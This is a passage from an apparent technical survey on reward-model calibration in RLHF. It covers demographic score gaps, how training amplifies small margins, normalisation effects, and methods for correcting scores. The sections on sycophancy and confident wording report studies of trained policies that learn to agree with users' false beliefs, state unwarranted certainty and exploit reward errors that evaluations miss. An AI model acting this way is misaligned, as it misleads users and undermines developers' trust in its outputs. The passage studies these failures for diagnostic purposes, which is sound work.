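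### The same response for a different person

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) controlled for content by making pairs of prompts that were identical except that one mentioned a white person and the other a Black person, or one a man and the other a woman. They used only the 1,737 pairs that a language model labelled as deserving the same answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. The model followed a labelling policy that the researchers wrote with experts.

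A lightly trained policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent reward model, then scored each response under both versions of the prompt. The researchers kept only responses without race or gender terms that would need changing, so the response was word for word the same both times. Positive figures in the table mean a higher score under the white or male prompt:

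| Attribute changed | All responses | Responses written for white or male prompts | Responses written for Black or female prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The white prompt produced the higher score in 69% of comparisons and the male prompt in 74%. Demir and colleagues divide the differences into two parts. One is a constant advantage of about 0.24 for white and male prompts, which cancels when training compares only responses to the same prompt. The other is a bonus for responses under the prompt they were written for, averaging 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus doesn't cancel because it changes the margins between responses.

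The bonus is easier to interpret as a probability. Suppose one response was written for the male prompt and another for the female prompt, and the reward model's margin between them averages zero across the two prompts. The gender bonus then gives the response written for the male prompt a 0.54 chance of being preferred under that prompt and a 0.46 chance under the female one. For race, the figures are 0.52 and 0.48. If people's preferences between the responses don't depend on who is asking, the reward model can't be calibrated under both prompts.

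These average shifts are small compared with some of the errors in earlier sections, but the effect on particular responses may be larger. The test also excluded responses whose mentions of race or gender would have needed changing, and these might be the most closely tailored to the user. It covers one reward model, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people could disagree about when an answer should stay the same.

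Image reward models provide some supporting evidence. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored sets of images that differed mainly in a person's apparent race or gender. Two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, generally scored images of white people highest. When the prompt named an occupation, scores also varied with the share of women in that job in US employment statistics. The images in each comparison shared a prompt, so these gaps are differences in margin, but the study doesn't test whether the margins match human votes.

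### Calibration by group and by rater

None of these studies compares a text reward model's predicted preference probabilities with votes from different demographic groups. The closest direct measurement is of individual raters. Raj trained a reward model on PRISM's pooled preferences and tested how well its scores predicted the ratings that 1,394 participants gave on a scale of 0 to 100.

When one formula converted the model's scores into ratings for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points. Fitting a separate formula to each person's ratings reduced it to 23.3. Most of the improvement came from adjusting for how generously each person rated responses overall, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. Adjusting only for how strongly a person's ratings rose with the model's score reduced it by 0.7%.

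Someone who adds 20 points to every rating still prefers the same response by the same amount, so a person's general generosity doesn't affect how they compare two responses. Raj's result is therefore good evidence that people use rating scales differently, but weak evidence that the reward model's preference probabilities are wrong for particular people. The individual formulas did reduce the average log loss on pairs by 5.7%, but the median hardly changed, so a minority of users accounted for the gain.

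*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studies a different task, comparing models' predictions of how severe people will consider a cyberbullying comment with the judgements of men and women. Recalibrating a shared model improved its Brier score by 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women, but left a gap of nearly 0.04 between the two groups' scores. This gap may not reflect a difference in calibration, since the Brier score also depends on how much people disagree, and the paper recommends measuring each group against its own best achievable score.

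*Labels have Human Values* (2026) groups annotations by the values they express rather than by demographic category, and aims for predictions that are calibrated within every value group, including overlapping ones. Unlike a standard reward model, its model receives the value group as an input. Like the cyberbullying study, the paper concerns subjective labels for texts, not preferences between a chatbot's responses.

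Researchers could already run a direct audit with the Community Alignment dataset from Zhang and colleagues. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies 2,387 annotators in it with at least 20 responses each. If 400 of them came from one country and gave 20 votes each, the country's overall rate of agreement with the reward model would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, even if individual rates varied by a standard deviation of 10 points. Country and language overlap, as in the earlier Hindi example, so the auditor should compare groups on the same prompts in the same language.

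Reward models trained for particular countries also need this kind of test. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) checks whether such models' scores rank survey answers by how common each one is in the country. A model could rank the answers correctly and still predict 95% support for an answer that 60% of people choose.

### Differences within groups

Group averages can mislead about individuals. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained why raters' fitted formulas differed. Only gender had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in how generously people rated. Knowing a rater's gender would narrow the likely range of their generosity by less than 1%.

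This doesn't rule out calibration gaps between groups. Raj's analysis concerns how people use the rating scale across all their conversations, while a group might differ only on a particular subject, such as religion. A gap can also matter even when most disagreement is within groups. Suppose 55% of group X and 45% of group Y prefer response A. Two people from the same group disagree 49.5% of the time, and two people from different groups disagree 50.5% of the time, so knowing someone's group helps very little in predicting their preference. But a reward model that predicts 0.55 for everyone is calibrated for X and overestimates support for A in Y by 10 percentage points.

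A person's stated profile may also reveal little about the preferences behind their votes. *Drift* (2025) raises this problem with PRISM, whose participants described themselves and judged responses separately, and notes that each participant contributes at most 50 examples. With 50 votes and 70% agreement, one person's agreement rate has a standard error of 6.5 points, so it can reveal only a severe calibration error.

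Small groups have a similar problem. PRISM participants supply about 19 preference pairs each on average, so a group of 20 people has about 380. If agreement with the reward model varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points, the group's agreement rate has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Two such groups would have to differ by about nine points for the difference to be statistically significant, even without correcting for testing many groups. *PLURAL* (2026) describes PRISM as heavily weighted towards Western countries and its samples as too small to train country-specific models. By contrast, it obtained 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil from Community Alignment.

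Larger samples help only if the data link each vote to a rater and that rater's characteristics. Halpern and colleagues show that once a dataset drops annotators' identities and keeps only the share of votes for each response, nobody can recover the groups.

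## What training on an unevenly calibrated reward does to the model

The audits described so far measured a reward model's errors on fixed sets of responses. The effect of those errors on the policy depends on how training uses the scores. Some errors cancel out before they affect the policy, while training amplifies others until the policy almost never produces a response that 40% of people prefer.

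### From margins to the policy's answers

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus β × KL. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. For a single prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, r(y) is the response's score, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective then equals β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term is fixed and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π matches π*.

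Comparing two responses removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^(margin/β).

In a calibrated Bradley–Terry model, e raised to the reward margin between responses A and B gives the odds that a person prefers A. If 60% of people prefer A, those odds are 1.5. Training with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power, which is about 58, so a policy that was equally likely to give either response now gives A 98.3% of the time. Even with a perfectly calibrated reward, then, the policy rarely gives the response that 40% of people prefer. The policy would keep the 60/40 split at β = 1, but *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which derives the same result, reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

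Overconfidence adds to the effect. The table shows how often the best policy gives A when the true split is 60/40:

| Reward model's probability for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (calibrated) | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 90% | 99.998% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 99.7% | Over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, the trained model gives B, the minority's choice, about once in 59 answers with the calibrated reward and once in 59,000 with the overconfident reward, which predicts 0.75. The difference matters more when the starting model favours B. If it gave B 90% of the time, training would reduce that to 13.5% with the calibrated reward and to about 0.015% with the overconfident one.

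With a small β, an error about which response people prefer does more damage than an error about how many prefer it. If most people prefer A but a length bias leads the reward model to give B a 0.55 chance of winning, the policy produces B 88% of the time. Best-of-six sampling returns A 98.4% of the time when the reward model scores A higher, however small the margin.

These figures describe the end point of training, and developers often stop earlier. Some sharpening can be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the Anthropic data they used, and that much of this may be random error, in which case favouring the majority removes noise. But sharpening also removes variety that the policy may need. In one of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use classical methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates will work.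 A policy that kept the 40% share would have a 99% chance of trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts, compared with 16% if sharpening cut the share to 1.7%.

Doubling every margin has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who chooses β by looking at the results can compensate for uniform overconfidence without knowing about it. Uneven overconfidence is harder to correct this way. If margins are right on clear prompts but three times too large on contested ones, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.033 on the contested prompts, so no single β suits both.

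### Offsets and normalisation

As the first section explained, adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the best policy. But the offset does matter when developers compare scores across prompts, such as when they keep only high-scoring examples for a training set. Suppose a reward model gives a bad medical answer 4.5 and a good one 5.5, but gives a bad poem 1.5 and a good one 2.5. A cut-off of 4 keeps both medical answers and discards both poems. Demir and colleagues faced a similar problem when comparing a policy's answers to two versions of a prompt, so they scored both sets of answers under the same version.

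Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, compares only responses to the same prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average score from each one and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from each response. Subtracting the average removes any offset, but dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the margin. Suppose each group has eight responses, four on each side of a question:

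| Prompt | Scores | Probability for the favourite | Average subtracted | Also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 0.1 and 0 | 0.52 | +0.05 and −0.05 | +1 and −1 |
| Clear | 4 and 0 | 0.98 | +2 and −2 | +1 and −1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the contested prompt as much influence on the policy as the clear one. By a rough calculation, with groups of eight responses that differ only in which side they take, training at β = 1 would settle at about 90% for the favoured side, however small its margin. Without the division, training would keep the 52/48 split. Real responses differ in many other ways, which increases the standard deviation and weakens the effect.

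The division also makes training insensitive to overconfidence that multiplies every score for a prompt by the same factor. In standard GRPO, the order and relative spacing of the responses' scores matter most, while in the version without the division, the size of the margins matters too. An auditor therefore needs to know which version the developers use before deciding how serious an overconfident slice is.

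### Why calibration affects the updates

A more general argument for calibration applies when the score is meant to be the probability that a response is correct. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads a coding agent's attempt to fix a software problem and estimates the probability that the fix works. In simple reinforcement learning, each attempt makes similar attempts more likely, in proportion to its reward. The ideal reward is 1 for a fix that works and 0 for one that doesn't. Shum, Hui and colleagues argue that a calibrated score produces the same update on average as the ideal reward, because 70% of the attempts that score 0.7 do work.

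The argument also requires that, among attempts with the same score, success be unrelated to the direction in which each attempt moves the policy. For example, a reward model that gives every attempt 0.7 when 70% of them succeed is perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing because all attempts earn the same reward.

The same condition explains why errors that cancel in a pooled audit may not cancel in training. If scores are 10 points too high for quick patches and 10 too low for thorough rewrites, the pooled calibration can look perfect while training moves the policy towards quick patches. Miscalibration can also make the updates less noisy, although Shum and colleagues claim that it always makes them noisier. For example, halving every calibrated score would make the updates smaller and less noisy.

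Their experiments began with two early reward models that seemed equally good at choosing the best of several attempts. The first raised an agent's success rate by 4.7 percentage points and the second by 4.5. In reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement and the second led to a collapse. The first model's calibration error was about a third of the second's, and it was also better at scoring successful attempts above failed ones, with an AUROC 0.095 higher.

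They later trained agents with four kinds of reward and tested them on other coding tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Reward used in training | SWE-Bench Live (Lite) | SWE-Bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-Bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Software tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
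| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The poorly calibrated model did far worse, but it had also been trained on 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM, and was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of miscalibration, but it does show that a reward model can be good at picking the best attempt and still be bad for training.

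### Training with a calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, changed only the reward in their training recipe. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 5,584 mathematics problems. Without seeing the answer key, a 27-billion-parameter judge estimated the probability that each final answer was correct. They rescaled these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept the scaling fixed during training. They omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards so that the size of the probabilities could affect the updates.

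For comparison, they took the judge's underlying language model, used its ordinary next-word probabilities and rescaled them in the same way. They tested each policy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Reward | MATH500 accuracy after training | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% | n/a |
| Random | 72.8% | n/a |
| Ordinary language-model judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| FuturixAI judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
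| Answer key | 76.9% | n/a |

Training on the FuturixAI judge's rewards worked about as well as training on the answer key, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −1.8 to +1.5 points. The random reward produced almost no gain, so the improvement came from what the judge rewarded. But the authors work for FuturixAI, which built the judge, and each result comes from a single training run. The judge is also far larger than the policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on its rewards would improve a model of its own size.

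They then trained on only the 1,758 problems that the starting model had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge was overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. After 50 steps, the policy trained with the judge scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17), though the policy trained with the judge also did worse on the training problems (19.6% against 23.0%).

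If the judge had been overconfident by exactly 11 points on every answer, this would not have affected training, because subtracting the group average removes a constant. The narrow gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers probably mattered more. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, compared with 1 and 0 from the answer key. But the judge also gave partial credit for the steps before the first error, which raised the rewards of wrong answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of partial credit.

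Errors in opposite directions may also have partly cancelled in the first run. The judge's average probability was about five points too low throughout training, and the hard problems made up 31% of the training set. If the judge was 11 points overconfident on the hard problems in that run too, it must have been about 12 points underconfident on the rest.

The judge's calibration also varied by subject when the researchers tested it on answers from other models. Of the answers it originally rated more than 90% likely to be correct, 94% were right on MMLU-Pro, a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions, but only 76% were right on graduate-level science and 74% on code. The reward's success on ordinary mathematics problems therefore doesn't guarantee that it would work as well for programming.

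### Agreement with the user

Reinforcement learning can also turn a modest tendency in the scores into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how often a policy agrees with a user's false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over responses that agree, m₀ the average over responses that correct the user, and Z the average over all responses. Their formula for the best policy, with β defined as in this section, is

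change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Agreement rises if m₁ is greater than m₀. The change also depends on p(1 − p), so it is small if the starting model almost never agrees.

Because e^(r/β) grows so quickly with r, a few very high scores can determine the outcome of training. Suppose a starting model agrees with the user 20% of the time and corrects them the rest of the time. All its corrections score 1. Of the responses that agree, 95% score 0, but 5% are especially flattering and score 2. The average score for agreement is only 0.1, so the reward model seems to favour correction. At β = 1, training reduces agreement from 20% to 11%. At β = 0.1, it raises agreement to 99.6%, nearly all of it from the flattering responses, which an audit of typical responses could easily miss because they made up only 1% of the starting model's output.

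Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. The mathematics almost requires this effect, so the 30–40% figure is more informative. That figure may not match the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers told the language model which side to take.

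A reward model can produce this effect even if it is perfectly calibrated to human preferences. If 60% of raters prefer the response that agrees with a user's mistake, the calibrated prediction is 0.60, and at β = 0.1 the policy learns to agree 98% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the problem is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they may believe a mistake in the prompt. If so, datasets such as PRISM and Chatbot Arena, where raters write the prompts, may reward agreement more than datasets with independent judges, although raters who wrote the prompts know better what they meant.

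### Confident wording

Reward models also favour responses that express high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a confidence rating to the end of responses from RewardBench, either low (0–3 out of 10) or high (7–10). Given two copies of the same good response, the reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. For bad responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374.

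The ratings could also reverse whether the model scored a good response above a bad one. ArmoRM scored the bad response higher in 8% of the original pairs, and in 59% when the bad response had a high rating and the good one a low rating. A second model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, had a weaker bias. It scored the bad response higher in 25% of the original pairs and in 36% with those ratings.

Leng and colleagues also found that language models trained on human preferences stated higher confidence in their answers than earlier versions of the same models. Training on a reward that favours certainty would be expected to have this effect. But the comparison used existing models, and it doesn't by itself show that the reward model's bias caused the change.

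A more direct experiment found that training had little effect on the calibration of the probabilities a model assigns to answer options. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. The model's calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103. This change was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so it is not evidence of the collapse in the paper's title. The test did not measure the confidence the model expressed in words. The training may also have been too weak, since Qwen3-8B often corrected the planted answers when Sahoo tested it beforehand.

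### How the damage can pass an evaluation

An evaluation can miss these changes because most of its prompts are easy. Suppose training raises a policy's win rate by 5 points on the 90% of prompts that are clear and lowers it by 20 points on the rest. The overall win rate still rises by 2.5 points.

On prompts where people disagree, a policy can score better after it stops giving the answer that a minority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. One policy always gives A, and another gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If a randomly chosen person compares one answer from each policy, and identical answers count as half a win, the policy that always gives A wins 54% of the time. Its win rate rises to 70% if the comparison is made by an automated judge that always picks the majority's choice.

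An evaluation also misses errors that it shares with the reward model. A judge that marks down clarifying questions, as described earlier, will favor a policy that has learned never to ask them. A test set can't show how training affected contested prompts if developers removed those with divided votes. Agnihotri and Kapoor used reference answers instead of the judge in their final evaluation. This is a good safeguard for mathematics, but it isn't available for contested questions because they have no reference answers.

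Demir and colleagues report that standard reinforcement learning improved overall response quality but widened the differences in quality between responses to prompts that mentioned different demographic groups. A developer who tracked only average quality would have missed the widening differences.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after the model became excessively agreeable, which may be an example of uneven calibration affecting a widely used product. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI attributes regressions in behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training, which fits the mechanism they describe. But this isn't evidence that a reward model was miscalibrated, because a reward that accurately predicted users' immediate approval could have had the same effect.

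### When an imperfect reward still works

A reward model can still be useful when its calibration is uneven. Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models trained on easier mathematics problems could supervise a policy on harder ones. Similarly, Agnihotri and Kapoor found that even on hard problems, where their judge was overconfident, training improved MATH500 accuracy by 1.9 points over the starting model (95% interval 0.2 to 3.8).

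This is probably because the judge still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89 on the hard problems. Training can still improve the model when the judge's probabilities are too high, as long as better answers get higher rewards.

The main comparison, between the FuturixAI judge and an ordinary judge, is also evidence against giving calibration too much weight. The FuturixAI judge had about half the calibration error, but the policy trained with it scored only 1.3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was small partly because the policy's answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of the groups of eight, and a better judge of correctness can add little in those cases.

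Benchmark accuracy is not a reliable substitute either. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier studies in which it was a poor predictor of training results, and the two SWE-RM models that were equally good at picking winners are a clear example. A low score on one part of a benchmark is therefore a reason to test what training does there, but it doesn't prove that training will go wrong.

This more reassuring evidence comes mainly from mathematics, where a better ordering of answers means more correct ones. On a contested prompt, training on a reward model that orders the responses exactly as the majority would can still remove the minority's choice. Success on hard mathematics problems is weak evidence about that risk.

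### Logging calibration during training

The policy's responses change during training, so a reward model that was calibrated on a fixed test set may not stay calibrated. On-policy measurement checks calibration on the responses the policy is currently producing. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this by checking all 25,600 training answers in a run against the answer key. They recorded the results but didn't use them as a reward, except in the run trained on the key. Anyone training on problems with known answers can do the same with little extra work.

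For preferences, developers need new human votes. At each checkpoint, they can take pairs of responses that the policy gave to the same prompt and ask people to choose between them. The log for each pair should include:

- the training step, the prompt's slices, and any slices based on the responses or the person judging;
- both raw scores, the group's average and standard deviation, and the final advantages;
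- the length of each response, and which side it takes on a contested question;
- the human vote, or the answer key's verdict.

The developers should fit the temperature before training and keep it fixed, because refitting it at every checkpoint would hide any overall rise in overconfidence. They can calculate the signed gap for each slice and compare it with the gap at the start of training. With 200 votes per slice at each checkpoint, the standard error of a change is about 5 points, so a rise of 10 points would be barely detectable. Five slices at five checkpoints would need 5,000 votes.

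Measuring calibration with on-policy pairs can also mislead. Once a policy gives answer A to a prompt 98% of the time, nearly all the pairs from that prompt will contain two versions of A. Calibration may then seem to improve because few pairs still compare the responses that people disagreed about. Developers should therefore rescore a fixed set of pairs from the starting model whenever they update the reward model, and track how often the policy takes each side.

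Some warning signs don't require new votes. If the average reward in a slice keeps rising but human ratings of a sample don't, the policy may be exploiting an error. If the standard deviation of scores is very small on contested prompts but the advantages are as large as elsewhere, the normalisation is turning slight preferences into large updates. If answers to one kind of prompt rapidly become less varied, that is another reason to collect votes on those prompts before training continues.

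## Correcting the scores of a trained reward model

When a reward model is miscalibrated on a slice of data, developers can sometimes correct its scores instead of retraining it. They can also use the corrected scores to relabel data for a short round of extra training. The simplest corrections change only the size of the margins between responses' scores, while more elaborate ones can also change which response scores higher.

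### A temperature for each slice

The worked audit used one temperature for every slice so that differences between slices would stay visible. To repair the model, developers can instead fit a temperature for each slice and divide the scores on its prompts by that number. For the 150 political pairs in the audit, the best value is about 7:

| Bin | Original confidence | Corrected confidence | Observed agreement |
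|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The corrected confidence is within about two percentage points of the observed agreement in every bin. But the temperature was fitted to the same 150 pairs, which are too few to estimate it precisely. Its 95% interval runs from about 3 to infinity, and an infinite temperature would mean that the margins contain no information about political preferences. Developers would need several hundred more votes to narrow that range, and new pairs to test the corrected confidence.

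If training uses raw scores, dividing the scores on political prompts by 7 has the same effect as raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.7 for those prompts alone. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give either of two responses, and the uncorrected reward model gives one of them a 0.80 chance of being preferred. The best policy would give that response more than 99.999% of the time before the correction and 88% of the time after it.

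However, dividing all the scores for a prompt by a positive number doesn't change which response scores highest, so best-of-N sampling returns the same response. It doesn't change standardised advantages either, because the scores' standard deviation is divided by the same number. Raj proves that multiplying scores by a positive number and adding a constant changes neither pair accuracy nor the best-of-N choice. Accuracy on PRISM was 68.34% both with and without the paper's own correction.

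A temperature per slice is therefore useful for reporting probabilities and for training on raw scores, but it can't make a good short answer outscore a worse long one. That requires a correction that depends on the response, and it should be added to or subtracted from the score. Dividing only the long responses' scores could lower or raise them, because the zero point is arbitrary. Halving would reduce a score of 6 to 3, but if every score were ten points lower, it would raise the same response's score from −4 to −2.

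### Removing the effects of length and style

The method that Huang and colleagues applied to 33 reward models takes each response's score and subtracts the estimated average score of responses of similar length. It requires only responses that the reward model has already scored, and no human votes. Suppose responses of about 500 characters score 1.2 on average and those of about 1,500 characters score 2.0. In a pair with one of each, the correction lowers the longer response's score by 0.8 more than the shorter one's. If the longer response was ahead by 0.5, it is now behind by 0.3.

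The researchers estimate these averages by fitting a smooth curve of score against length, giving more weight to responses of nearly the same length and less to outliers. Correcting the scores of 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred responses are enough to fit the curve.

Accuracy rose by 3.1 points on average, as mentioned earlier, and by 9.2 points for one model. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A common alternative, a fixed penalty per character, reduced it only to 0.21 and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Reward models use different score scales, so the same penalty is too weak for some and too strong for others. Applying the curve method to headers, lists and bold text instead of length raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

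Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train two language models. They took five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the better response in each pair without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares responses and a statistical adjustment removes the effect of length:

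| Policy and reward model | Before training | Original scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0% | 63.2% | 70.5% |

In the first row, training on the original scores lengthened the average response from 1,967 to 2,404 characters, while training on the corrected scores shortened it to 1,867. The win rates probably overstate the method's benefit, because neither the evaluation nor the corrected scores give credit for length. Training also lowered the average score on eight other benchmarks in all four cases. With Gemma and GRM, for example, the average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 after training on the original scores and to 58.3 after training on the corrected ones.

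The method assumes that length is unrelated to quality. Where that is wrong, developers can subtract only part of the estimated effect, but they need human votes to decide how much. They may also need a separate curve for tasks where people want detail, or the correction will make the reward model worse on those tasks.

Another weakness is that the curve pools raw scores from different prompts, which aren't comparable in a Bradley–Terry model. If responses to essay prompts are both long and high-scoring, the difference between prompts will look like a length bias. When each prompt has several responses, developers could avoid this by subtracting the prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve.

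*One Bias After Another* (2026) finds and reduces biases inside a reward model using linear probes, which are simple formulas that detect a feature in the model's internal activations. The method reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well for sycophancy or for sensitivity to the style of particular language models.

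### Correcting for the model that wrote the response

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use outside evidence to correct this last bias. They found that reward models gave unusually high scores to responses from certain language models, mostly small ones already trained on preference data. For example, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO sometimes scored higher than much stronger models.

The outside evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, which converts users' votes into an Elo rating for each language model. The difference between two ratings implies how often one model's response should win:

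expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of opponent − rating of model)/400)).

The correction has four steps:

1. Generate responses to 20,000 prompts from an overrated model and from a reference model, here GPT-4o-mini.
2. Score the responses and calculate the average predicted probability that the overrated model wins.
3. Find the constant that brings this average to the expected win rate when added to all of the overrated model's scores.
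4. Relabel each pair with the corrected scores and fine-tune the reward model on the new labels.

Suppose the overrated model's rating is 70 points below the reference model's, so it should beat the reference model 40% of the time, but the reward model gives it an average win probability of 80%. If the margins are similar across pairs, the constant is about −1.8. A response from the overrated model then loses any comparison it had been winning by less than 1.8.

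Zhu and colleagues measure the problem with a mismatch score. The score is the difference between the predicted and expected win rates, divided by either the expected win rate or one minus that rate, whichever is larger. In this example it is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67.

Of the five reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 was the most affected, with a mismatch of 0.64. After correction, its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 71.5% on RM-Bench as a whole and from 68.7% to 73.9% on the benchmark's chat questions. Fine-tuning on the uncorrected labels had almost no effect, so the gain came from the correction and not the extra training. But accuracy on the hard pairs, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, rose only from 47.5% to 49.3%, so the model was still overconfident on them. The reward model with the smallest mismatch, 0.16, lost 0.3 points.

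The researchers then sorted the prompts into categories and calculated the Skywork model's mismatch in each:

| Category | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | 0.322 |
| Instruction following | 0.411 |
| Creative writing | 0.538 |
| Code generation | 0.736 |
| Other | 0.875 |
| Factual questions | 0.894 |

If Gemma's expected win rate were 40% in every category, these figures would mean that the reward model gave it an average win probability of 0.59 on mathematics and 0.94 on factual questions. But an overall rating doesn't show differences in skill between categories. If users do prefer Gemma's answers in one category, using the overall rating will exaggerate the reward model's error there. Ratings for each category would be a better standard.

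A separate constant for each category raised average RM-Bench accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single constant in the same experiment. The gains were not closely related to the size of the mismatches. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on mathematics, which had the smallest mismatch, and by only 0.1 on code. The single-constant method scored 73.9% on chat in the main experiment and 72.5% in this one, so gains of a point or two in one domain may be due to chance.

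The corrected reward model was also more useful for training. Zhu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs labelled by either the original or the corrected Skywork model. They tested it on IFEval, which measures whether responses obey instructions that a program can check. Under lenient marking, the model followed 72.1% of instructions before training, 72.3% after training on the original labels and 74.5% after training on the corrected ones. Under strict marking, training on the corrected labels raised the starting model's score by only one point.

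Lowering all of one model's scores also penalises features typical of its writing. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones before the correction, but only 0.6 times as often after it. The correction had reversed the preference for emojis instead of removing it, and Elo ratings can't show whether users wanted that. An auditor should check the corrected model against human votes on individual pairs.

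### Small slices and single raters

With thousands of prompts per category, developers can estimate each correction fairly precisely. Most audits have much less data, and a correction fitted to a few dozen votes may add more error than it removes. Shrinkage is a standard statistical remedy that moves each slice's estimate towards the average of all slices, and moves it further when the estimate is less certain. The weight on a slice's own estimate is

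weight = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true gaps between slices and V is the squared standard error of this slice's measured gap.

Suppose the measured gap is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.07, as it would be with about 43 pairs at 70% agreement. If true gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the weight on the measured gap is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0049), or 0.34, and the best correction is about 0.05. With four times as many pairs, the standard error would be 0.035, and the best correction for the same measured gap would be about 0.10.

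To estimate τ², developers take the variance of the measured gaps across slices and subtract the average squared standard error. If the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 0.086 and each has a standard error of 0.07, τ² is 0.0074 − 0.0049 = 0.0025. If the result is negative, they set τ² to zero and give every slice the same correction.

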